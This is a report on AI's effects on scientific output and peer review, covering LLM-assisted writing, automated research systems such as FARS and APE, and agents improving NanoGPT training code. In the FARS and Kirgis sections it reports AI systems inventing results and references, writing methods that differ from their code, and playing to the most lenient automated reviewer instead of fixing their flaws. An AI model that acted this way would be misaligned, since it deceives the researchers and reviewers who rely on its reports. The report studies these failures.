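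Few researchers were waiting for any particular GNoME crystal. A chemist who wants a better battery has to pick a candidate, work out how to make it and measure how well it performs. At A-Lab's pace of 58 attempts in 17 days, trying all 381,000 crystals would take about 300 years. Chemists therefore have to choose a few, and their choice is only as good as the calculation that ranks the candidates. This is the same problem of predictive validity that limited drug screening.

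A longer list of predicted crystals could still eventually lead to useful materials. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that most breakthroughs in materials, including high-temperature superconductors and lithium-ion batteries, came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew. But chemists could measure samples of those compounds, and almost none of GNoME's crystals are available to measure.

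## Scientists and programmers using language models

AlphaFold does one specialised job, whereas a language model can help with tasks that nearly all researchers share, such as drafting a paper, fixing code or finding earlier work. People still choose the question and decide what to publish, so the gain depends largely on what they do with the time they save.

### Do scientists who use language models write more papers?

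*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They appeared between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

To detect AI writing, researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. This let them estimate how much of a later abstract a model had written. They counted an author as a user from the month of the author's first abstract in which that share passed a threshold. Compared with similar non-users, users' monthly output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43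 to 89 percent, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time.

Much of this increase may come from the way the study dates adoption. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) explain the problem in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. Suppose an author writes one paper a month on average, and a detector flags 20 percent of all papers at random. Suppose also that the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for random events. The month before the first flag has no flagged papers, and such months tend to have fewer papers, 0.8 on average. Later months can include flagged papers, so they average 1. Output therefore seems to rise by 25 percent after "adoption", although the author has changed nothing.

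Renault and his co-authors repeated the arXiv analysis and found an average increase of about 43 percent. They then counted each author as an adopter from that author's first abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find", and got about 45 percent. When they flagged papers at random, they got about 35 percent.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the bias exists but not that it explains the whole increase. They compared the real detector with random flags set to the same rate, and the real detector still gave 13 to 20 percent more output. When they included future adopters in the comparison group, so that both groups had the same bias, the increase was about 7 percent, which they consider a lower bound. They don't claim that AI caused any of these increases, since people may take up a new tool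 just when they have a lot to write.

Other studies of real papers have similar weaknesses. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study by Filimonovic and colleagues that matched adopters in the social and behavioural sciences with similar peers. The adopters' output was 15 percent higher in 2023 and 36 percent higher in 2024, but this study also inferred adoption from the papers' text. The tools of those years probably increased output modestly, and 60 percent looks too high.

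### Polished writing became a worse guide to quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether complex writing went with better research. They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on the length of sentences and words, and quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted.

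Eighteen months is a short time to get a paper published, but the same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The result means that editors can no longer take sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work and have to read the argument instead. Each paper therefore takes longer to check, just as authors are submitting more of them. The result doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

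### Did AI triple scientists' output?

The largest estimates come from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. It identifies 310,957 papers (0.75 percent) that used AI, mostly older machine learning, such as neural networks that classify images, rather than language models. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations.

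Even if AI had no effect, we would expect scientists who use it to have written more papers than those who don't, because a scientist who writes more papers has more chances to write one that uses AI. Suppose that of every 100 scientists, 80 write 5 papers each and 20 write 50 each over careers of the same length, and that 0.75 percent of all papers, chosen at random, use AI. Scientists with at least one AI paper will have written about 36 papers on average, three times the average of about 12 for the others.

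Real careers differ from this example, so it doesn't prove that the whole gap comes from who adopts AI. Hao and colleagues report that AI users still did better than scientists with similar early careers, and conclude that AI itself contributes. But scientists with similar early careers can later differ in funding, ambition or the size of their laboratory. Hao and colleagues concede that they cannot fully establish cause and effect, so the factor of 3.02 is best read as a description of the people who use AI.

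### Did AI narrow what scientists study?

Hao and colleagues also report that AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". They used a language model to place each paper at a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the diameter of the region that each sample of papers covered. The diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for samples of AI papers than for samples of other papers, which does not mean that the AI papers covered 4.63 percent fewer topics.

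The figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. Adding a cluster of AI papers to a field doesn't change what the other papers cover. The field narrows only if scientists leave other subjects to join the cluster, which the comparison doesn't measure. Scientists might do so, since AI papers are concentrated in subjects with plenty of data and attract more citations.

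Papers that cite the same AI paper are 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists crowd around popular problems without building on each other's work, and that some of them duplicate it. As evidence, they note that the closest pairs of papers that don't cite each other are 76.5 percent closer in subject than the closest pairs that do. Part of that difference could arise because there were ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, and the closest pair in a larger group tends to be closer.

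Other evidence on narrowing is mixed. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also finds that AI-based research is concentrated in fewer topics, and that journals retract it more often. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI score higher on novelty, especially when researchers adapt the AI to their field. Both findings can be right, because each paper can differ from earlier work while the new papers resemble one another. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI made individual pieces of creative writing more novel but also more similar to one another.

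Language models may also broaden what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited slightly newer work and more books, and showed no shift towards highly cited papers. One might have expected such a shift, because Chu and Evans found that large fields keep citing the same famous papers, and chatbots might recommend those papers too. Kusumegi and colleagues' estimates here also date adoption by the first flagged abstract, but it is less clear how the bias would affect the choice of references.

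### More submissions at one journal

Studies of published papers miss rejected ones. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined all 6,957 first submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* since January 2021, using a commercial detector, Pangram, to estimate the amount of AI writing in each abstract. Submissions were 42 percent higher in 2024–25 than in 2022–23. Those with little or no AI writing declined, so AI-assisted submissions rose by more than the total did, although many of their authors would presumably have submitted something without AI.

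The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release. The last column, calculated from the journal's counts, includes only papers that editors had rejected after review or invited the authors to revise.

| AI writing in the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Invited, among reviewed papers with a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 23% |
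| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 24% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 15% |

The 3.2 percent for papers with the most AI writing is probably too low. About a third of the papers in that group that went to reviewers were still awaiting a decision, presumably because they were recent submissions. Among papers with a decision, heavy AI use still goes with a lower chance of success, but the difference is smaller. Papers with more than 30 percent AI writing made up a quarter of submissions but only 11 percent of invitations to revise.

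AI writing may not be why the papers got worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, those with more AI writing had no clear disadvantage in editors' decisions. This suggests that AI mostly increased submissions from people whose papers already tended to be rejected. Incentives probably mattered too. Since 2005, a ranking of business schools has counted publications in 24 journals, including the one studied. Schools that had responded by publishing more in those journals also had a larger increase in AI-assisted submissions after ChatGPT's release, though Gartenberg and colleagues call their measure of incentives noisy.

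### The break in arXiv's growth

If language models had greatly raised the output of a large share of scientists by 2024, the increase should be visible in arXiv's totals. The physicist Carlo Contaldi (2026) fitted an exponential trend to the monthly counts, allowed for seasons and weekdays, and searched for months when the growth rate changed. He did not try to detect AI writing. An AI agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out many steps by itself) did most of the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

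From 2022 to November 2025, arXiv submissions outside computer science grew by 8 percent a year, close to the site's historical rate. Submissions in computer science grew by 24 percent a year as AI research expanded. These rates fit a small effect of language models on output better than a large one. If a fifth of authors had used language models and each had written 36 percent more, the total would have risen by about 7 percent, nearly an extra year's growth. If each had written only 7 percent more, the rise would have been 1.4 percent, which would be hard to see in data that vary by several percent from month to month.

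Growth in submissions then changed between December 2025 and February 2026, a few months after companies released models that could work alone for long periods. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science averaged 17 percent above their trend. Mathematics papers more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026.

The increase was largest in fields where someone can do a whole project at a desk. Annual growth in theoretical particle physics rose from 4 to 22 percent, while in experimental particle physics it fell from 14 to 11 percent. Single-author papers rose by about 70 percent in both mathematics and condensed-matter physics, and by 44 percent in quantitative biology, even though the total number of papers in quantitative biology fell. Contaldi infers that the new tools let people complete research problems, not just write them up.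 The timing and pattern support this, but the counts cannot show which papers involved AI, or whether the number of useful theorems grew in proportion to the number of mathematics papers.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, with no more than three under way at once. It blamed the surge in submissions partly on a few people who submitted very large numbers of papers. Contaldi found that about two thirds of the growth in mathematics came from an increase in the number of authors. Only 23.5 percent of September's mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month, so the cap could have affected at most that share. By 23 October, arXiv had already received 14 percent more papers than in all of October 2025.

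### Why saved time can go into more papers

A scientist who saves a month on writing can spend it on better research or on another paper. Suppose a scientist has 12 months, each paper takes w months to write and h months to research, and a paper's value is the square root of its research months, so that each additional month adds less than the one before. The total value over the year is

12 · √h / (w + h)

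This is highest when h = w, so the scientist should spend as long on research as on writing. The table starts with two months of writing per paper and shows the best choice in each case.

| Situation | Papers | Research months per paper | Value per paper | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Writing twice as fast | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Research twice as fast | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
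| Writing twice as fast, at most three papers | 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 5.2 |

In this example, faster writing and faster research each raise the total value of the research by 41 percent. But faster writing doubles the number of papers and makes each worth about 30 percent less. It also doubles reviewers' work, and leaves people worse off than before if they use only the best result. The example assumes that the scientist cares only about the total value of the research. A scientist whose employer counts papers would do even less research for each one.

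The square root is an arbitrary choice, but faster writing shortens the research for each paper whenever additional months of research bring diminishing returns. If a paper takes a long time to write however much research it reports, it makes sense to do a lot of research for each one, but once writing takes less time, the scientist does better by stopping sooner and starting something new.

A cap like arXiv's can change that choice. Under a cap of three papers a year, the scientist puts the saved time into research, and each paper becomes 22 percent better than before AI. The total is 13 percent lower than without the cap, but reviewers have half as many papers to read. arXiv's actual cap is 24 papers a year, which most scientists would never reach.

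Checking the AI's work also takes up some of the saved time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* describes a model by Grafström in which AI creates so much extra checking that academics probably end up working more. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of those who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

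### How peer review can become overloaded

Carl Bergstrom and Kevin Gross modelled how a rise in submissions affects peer review in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2025). Journals seldom pay reviewers, so they can't attract more of them by raising wages. When submissions increase, editors have to ask the same reviewers to do more or turn to less qualified ones. Reviews become less accurate, which gives authors of weak papers a better chance at good journals. More of them then submit to those journals, and the load on reviewers grows again.

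Suppose getting a weak paper into a good journal is worth 20 days of work to an author, and preparing a submission takes two days. The author will submit the paper if the chance of acceptance is above 10 percent. If careful reviewers accept only 5 percent of weak papers, nobody submits one. If overworked reviewers accept 15 percent, authors do submit them, and the additional papers make the reviewers even busier.

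AI can start this cycle even while reviewers are still careful. If it cuts preparation from two days to half a day, authors need only a 2.5 percent chance of acceptance, so the 5 percent chance is now good enough. Editors could break the cycle by quickly rejecting weak papers. At *Organization Science*, they rejected 62 percent of the papers with more than 30 percent AI writing before any reviewer saw them, though somebody still had to read those papers.

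Reviewers can also use AI to save time. Gartenberg and colleagues found more AI writing in reviews after ChatGPT's release, and the reviews with AI writing focused more on theory and less on data than those written by people. This is worrying if readers rely on reviewers to find errors in the data. Reviewers already miss some simple errors. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, ten times the rate in 2023.

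### More code, but few more releases

Programming is a useful comparison because computers record each step from writing code to using it. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code through a pull request, which a colleague may check before accepting. If the change causes trouble, someone can revert (undo) it. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues (2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI, while the share later reverted stayed flat.

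The revert rate stayed stable, so by this measure the additional changes were about as good as the earlier ones. The number of reverted changes also roughly doubled, however. The revert rate doesn't capture code that works but that nobody needed, or that will be hard to maintain in a few years.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases, the finished versions that programmers give to users, by only 30 percent. They found no matching rise in downloads.

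A gain can shrink this much because writing code is only part of making a release. Programmers also have to decide what to build, test it and fix problems that arise when different parts meet. Suppose that writing code originally took 36 percent of the work, and that it becomes 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a 180 percent increase. Each release then takes

0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the original work, so the same people can make 1.3 times as many releases. The 36 percent is simply the share that would match the two results. If it were right, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56) until people also sped up the other steps.

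The gap may have other causes. AI may write more code than a person would to do the same job, or programmers may put more changes into each release. Either would increase coding activity without increasing the number of releases.

Downloads depend on what users want. Most people need only one calendar program, so a second one mainly takes users from the first, much as scientists compete for readers. Still, downloads can understate the benefit of new software. A biologist who writes a small program for her own laboratory may save weeks of work even if nobody else downloads it, and better versions of a popular program can help its existing users.

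### Could AI slow science down?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the number of scientific papers has already grown much faster than scientific progress, and that AI will probably widen this gap. They compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a tollbooth. If a field is limited by its ability to recognise and absorb new ideas, more papers will only add to the backlog.

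They also argue that AI could do active harm. Scientists who use AI methods they don't understand can make errors that colleagues then build on. Accurate predictions can also remove the pressure to find a better explanation. Astronomers who believed that the Sun circled the Earth could keep improving their predictions by adding more circles to their model, and better tools for adding them might have made the wrong theory last longer.

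But useless papers slow progress only if they take time from something better or mislead people. Editors and reviewers at *Organization Science* had more weak papers to handle, which is some evidence that such papers take time, but the cases above don't show that the journal found fewer good papers as a result. The published record of the past century can't settle the matter either, because the measures of breakthroughs are poor and nobody knows how much progress there would have been with fewer papers.

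AI might also help review research. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in early 2024 that gave a randomly chosen group of authors AI-written criticism of their manuscripts. They made substantive revisions, so at least some of them found the criticism worth acting on. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of adopters, although a revised paper isn't necessarily a better one. If AI can reliably find errors and direct readers to good work they would have missed, it could increase the number of results that a field can use.

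The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that output can rise much faster than useful results. They also suggest that AI may reduce progress, which is possible but unproven. Whether it does depends largely on whether AI improves checking as quickly as it increases the amount to check.

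## Papers written from start to finish by AI

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a program that chose a question in machine learning, ran the experiments and wrote the paper for as little as $15. Other systems followed, and by April 2026 a project in Zurich had produced 912 economics papers. Since people do none of the research, anyone can get ten times as many papers by paying for ten times as much computing. Whether this also brings ten times as many useful results depends on how good the papers are and how often they repeat one another.

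### How a system turns a topic into a paper

The company Analemma built FARS (Fully Automated Research System), which wrote 166 papers about AI in 417 hours. The run began on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026). Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe four stages:

1. People give the system nine broad topics and let it go beyond them. One agent searches papers and code, looks for gaps and lists possible directions. Another agent criticises these to remove weak ones. The first then drafts a proposal around a single hypothesis, and a third accepts it, rejects it or sends it back.
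2. A planning agent turns the proposal into an ordered list of tasks, which include running existing methods for comparison and testing the new one.
3. An experiment agent writes and runs the code one task at a time, while a reviewing agent checks that the work matches the proposal.
4. An analysis agent decides which claims the results support, and a writing agent drafts the paper and checks its numbers and citations.

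Most of these checks test whether the work follows the plan. FARS chooses between better and worse ideas mainly in the first stage, before running any experiments. That stage can't be very strict, because after repeated rejections the system sends forward its best draft. If the hypothesis then fails, the system can write up the failure, which is useful if the test was a good one.

Google's AI Co-Scientist also screens ideas early, according to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026). It discards hypotheses that it classifies as already known, at first using only what the model learned in training.

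Language models are not yet good at this kind of screening. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues had 26 models propose hypotheses for the problems studied in recent preprints, and 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated the hypotheses. Three AI judges, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, rated the same hypotheses. The judges' ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the authors' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability of being true.

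If the authors were right, the arithmetic used for drug screening applies here. When such a judge picks the best of 10,000 ideas, the expected true value of that pick is 0.35 × 3.85, or about 1.35 standard deviations above average. A perfect judge would do as well choosing from only seven ideas.

### What reviewers thought of the FARS papers

Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers, 55 of whom sent in 282 usable reviews of 140 papers. The reviewers used a conference's scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where 6 means acceptance, but did not mark papers down for being short. The mean rating was 3.17, and nobody gave an 8 or a 10.

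Sixteen papers, or 11.4 percent, averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, only two averaged 6, which required a 6 from every reviewer. Those 95 papers received 36 sixes in 237 reviews. If the sixes had been assigned at random, we would expect about 1.3 papers to receive only sixes, so the reviews give little evidence that reviewers could agree on which papers were best.

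The run cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. If 11.4 percent of papers are good enough, each good one costs about $9,800. If the share is two in 95, each good one costs about $53,000, and reviewers have to read 47 or 48 papers to find one.

Reviewers rated the papers' presentation higher than their contribution, with averages of 2.46 and 2.00 on a four-point scale. About 93 percent of reviews criticised the experiments, most often for using too few datasets or for results that might not hold elsewhere.

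For 39 of the 140 papers, at least one reviewer also recorded an integrity problem, such as invented results, references that don't exist or a method that differs from the one in the code. Reviewers could look for these problems because they had the code and the experiment logs. A computer can check some mathematical proofs, but a person had to compare these papers with the files.

### Why did the AI Scientist's scores rise?

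An updated version of AI Scientist produced three papers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, and one passed review. Sachs (2026) reports in *AI researchers are coming* that about 70 percent of all submissions passed the first round, so one in three was not impressive. Even a system whose papers each have a 20 percent chance of acceptance would get at least one of three accepted about half the time.

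Sachs also reports that the AI Scientist's papers have steadily improved according to its own automated reviewer, but doesn't say why. Writing more papers of the same quality can raise the best score but not the average. A higher average has to come from better models, more computing per paper or a better-designed program, unless the developers score only selected papers or the way the reviewer scores them changes.

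A comparison by Tang and colleagues doesn't separate these causes either. They used one automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, to score papers from several systems on a scale from 0 to 10. The 71 papers that the original AI Scientist wrote with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.29, three from its second version averaged 2.40, and 165 from FARS averaged 5.00. But FARS spent about 75 times the original AI Scientist's $15 per paper, had a different design and presumably used newer models. To find the cause, we would need to run one program with old and new models on the same budget, and then one model on different budgets.

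Automated scores can also make papers look better than they are. Human reviewers gave the FARS papers an average of 3.23, counting each paper equally, while the automated reviewer gave them 5.00. Yet the automated reviewer rated fewer papers as good than the human reviewers did, giving only 1.8 percent a 6 or more. Its scores bunched around the middle of the scale, and Bao and colleagues found the same pattern in their AI judges. This bunching makes such judges a poor way to find the best of many papers.

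### AI papers and published economics papers

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich uses language models to find a policy question, download public data, write the statistical code and draft the paper. *HLER* (2026) mentions invented hypotheses and limited checks on feasibility as weaknesses of this approach.

APE compares its papers in pairs with recent papers from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li 2026) reports that the human papers win 82.9 percent of the time. The judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small language model, and economists might choose differently. The standard is high, however, because the human papers have already passed peer review at leading journals.

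Li examined whether the AI papers had worse ideas or worse execution. To judge the ideas, Li had a model summarise each paper's question and approach in one paragraph. Two models trained on past publication decisions then estimated the probability that the idea was exceptional. The average was 47.1 percent for 41 human papers and 16.5 percent for the 912 AI papers. For execution, Gemini gave the human papers 4.38 out of 5 and the AI papers 3.84.

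The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li attributes 71 percent of the difference in quality to ideas, which is 2.23 divided by the sum of the two gaps. This figure is less precise than it looks, because noisier scoring increases the standard deviation and makes a gap seem smaller. It still seems likely that ideas were the bigger weakness.

Only seven AI papers, or 0.8 percent, beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. About a quarter of the human papers would do so if the quality of ideas and execution were unrelated.

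The AI papers also relied more on a single method, difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that did not. It was the main method in 74 percent of the AI papers and 24 percent of the human papers. Li suggests this is partly because APE searches for policy changes that suit the method.

### Agents with an open research question

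In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is relying on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and extra money for experiments. People who had written the original papers graded the results.

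The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical problems they met. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders found a few minor results interesting but gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those the original authors had started with, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work. The grader Viet Nguyen called that conclusion "a huge leap."

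Automated reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later raised. The agents needed to redesign the research in response, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The same reviewer gave FARS its average score of 5.00.

A larger budget would probably not have helped, since both agents spent less than half of the money for model use. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program, and saw nearly all the same failures.

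Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who worked on the study, had previously argued that AI could slow science. The team has released the reviews so that others can check the grading, and plans further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

### Do AI systems keep having the same ideas?

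In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers rated AI ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts, at 5.64 compared with 4.84 out of 10. But ratings of single ideas don't measure how similar many AI ideas would be to one another.

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave five agent programs, each running five different models, sets of five related papers and asked for new research ideas. The programs produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Tang and Yang then measured how far apart the ideas were in meaning, as Hao and colleagues had done with papers. The average distance within an area was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5 percent closer together.

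The table shows the results by model. An AI idea's impact score is based on citations to the 20 human papers most similar to it. For human papers, the spread column covers papers from the same areas, and the impact column covers later papers that cite the starting ones.

| Model | Spread, AI ideas | Spread, human papers | Impact, AI ideas | Impact, human papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.518 | 0.585 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
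| Gemma 4 31B | 0.562 | 0.599 | 0.441 | 0.492 |
| Hermes 4 14B | 0.553 | 0.599 | 0.393 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.545 | 0.599 | 0.383 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 35B | 0.572 | 0.599 | 0.450 | 0.492 |

GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of ideas but was the only model to match human papers on impact. This suggests that a model can propose better ideas while repeating itself more. The impact score is weak evidence, though, because its correlation with actual citations was only 0.155 when Tang and Yang tested it on human papers.

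Using several models makes the ideas somewhat more varied, but the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, still less than between human papers. About 90 percent of the AI ideas included a method that was not in the five starting papers, but only 10.5 percent addressed a new question.

Some of the clustering may come from how Tang and Yang set up the test. Each AI idea drew on five papers, and blends of five papers tend to differ less from one another than single papers do.

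Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem before answering, produced a wider range of hypotheses than models that answer at once, such as GPT-4o. Model size did not fully explain the difference. They could not establish whether the reasoning models' range was wider or narrower than that of human scientists, but all the models were less likely than people to propose that something has no effect.

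Training can also help. *IdeaScientist* (2026) trained a system based on Qwen3.6-27B to generate research ideas. By the paper's own measure, the system's proposals became 48 percent more novel relative to other work in the same field.

### What clustering does to the thousandth paper

The earlier calculation of repeated ideas shows how much clustering can increase repetition. Suppose papers can draw on 1,000 ideas. Without clustering, each paper uses one of them at random. With clustering, 90 percent of papers use one of 100 favourite ideas, and 10 percent use one of the other 900.

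| Papers written | Different ideas, no clustering | Different ideas, clustering | Chance the last paper is new, no clustering | Chance the last paper is new, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 99% | 93% |
| 100 | 95 | 69 | 91% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 632 | 195 | 37% | 9% |

The first ten papers look almost equally varied with or without clustering, so a small sample of a system's work wouldn't reveal it. Going from 100 papers to 1,000 gives 6.6 times as many different ideas without clustering, but only 2.8 times as many with it.

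We can't work out the value of a real system's thousandth paper from the 7.5 percent figure. In the clustered example, two papers chosen at random share an idea less than 1 percent of the time. If different ideas are equally far apart with or without clustering, clustering reduces the average distance between papers by less than 1 percent, even though it eliminates more than two thirds of the ideas. But ideas could also be 7.5 percent closer together without any two being the same. Measuring the loss would require counting how many papers in a large batch report essentially the same finding.

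### What better models would change

The low scores mostly reflect the models and programs that people used, and newer ones may do better. A more capable agent could avoid weak experiments, invented references and giving up on a hypothesis too early. If half of the FARS papers had been good enough, instead of two in 95, reviewers would have needed to read only two papers on average to find a good one.

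Repetition is a separate problem that grows with the number of papers. Even if all 1,000 papers in the clustered example were flawless, they would contain only 195 different ideas. Readers would still have to read all 1,000, which would add to the overload in peer review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* concludes that trustworthy evaluation is already the main constraint.

A shared list of finished work could prevent many repeats, but the system would have to recognise an old idea in new words. Bao and colleagues found that existing automated measures of novelty did little better than chance at a related task, predicting which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings, and it chose correctly 69 percent of the time for biology.

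## AI agents improving AI training code

A computer program's speed is much easier to measure than an AI-written paper's quality. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, some competitors now use AI agents. Because people and agents work on the same code towards the same target, we can compare how much each speeds up training for a given amount of money.

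### The NanoGPT speedrun

The model in the speedrun has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the same size as the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. Every contestant trains it on eight H100 chips with text from the same collection of web pages. The clock stops when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts what comes next, falls to 3.28 on unseen text. Contestants can change the model's structure, the training method and the low-level code, and each new record builds on the last.

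METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, examined the 77 training-time records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

The contribution that spread furthest is Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun. An optimiser is the part of the training program that uses the model's errors to adjust its parameters. The adjustments usually follow a few dominant patterns, and Muon evens out these patterns so that the model also learns from the weaker ones. Cunningham and Shetty report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) that Muon cut the training time by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Companies have since used it to train models thousands of times as large, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

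Most of the speedup came from less original work. METR rated each record by how hard the idea was to think of. The shallow and moderate ideas together account for a 21-fold speedup, and the deep ones for a factor of only about 1.5. One record gained 30 percent by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library. The library was difficult to write, but the contestant only had to adopt it.

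By April 2026, four records credited an AI agent along with a person, and METR rated all four as shallow or moderate. Hiverge's agent gained about 1.2 percent by replacing slow Python loops with faster library calls. Intology's agent, Locus, saved about 0.9 percent by combining two operations so that the chip didn't have to store the intermediate result. An agent called Station found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

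METR doesn't treat this as strong evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. Four records are a small sample, and recent human records look much the same. We also don't know how much the agents' runs cost, how many failed, or how much guidance people gave the agents.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

To compare agents and people on cost, METR proposed a measure in July 2026 called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person who spend the same amount achieve the same improvement. With less money, the agent gives the better result, and with more, the person does. In symbols, METR (2026) defines it as the largest x for which

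s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Here s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars, and s_H(x) is the person's.

Suppose people gain 1 percent for every $2,500 spent, while an agent gains 2 percent in its first $500 and then finds nothing more. The expenditure horizon is $5,000, because people would have charged that much for the same 2 percent. But spending $5,000 on the agent saves nothing. The saving is largest at $500, when the agent has already done $5,000 worth of human work.

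The human cost of $2,500 per 1 percent is METR's rough estimate for the speedrun. Two of the top contributors said they spent about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8 percent faster. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. These estimates were too low for the six records METR could check, so METR multiplied them all by 1.58 and arrived at about 16 hours per 1 percent, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

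Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. One contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days to find one that worked. The estimate still leaves out a lot of thinking. One of the two contributors may spend weeks on ideas that aren't tied to any particular record, and one of them estimated this background work at roughly 500 hours over the year. METR's total for everyone since the contest began is only 1,650 hours. If human progress takes more hours than METR assumes, the agents' horizons should be longer.

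The cost of a 1 percent gain stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, this means the difficulty parameter β is close to zero. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. A β of 0.2, as for computer chips, would have raised the cost by only about 15 percent over that one doubling in speed, which is too small an increase to detect with estimates this rough.

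### Six agent runs on the speedrun

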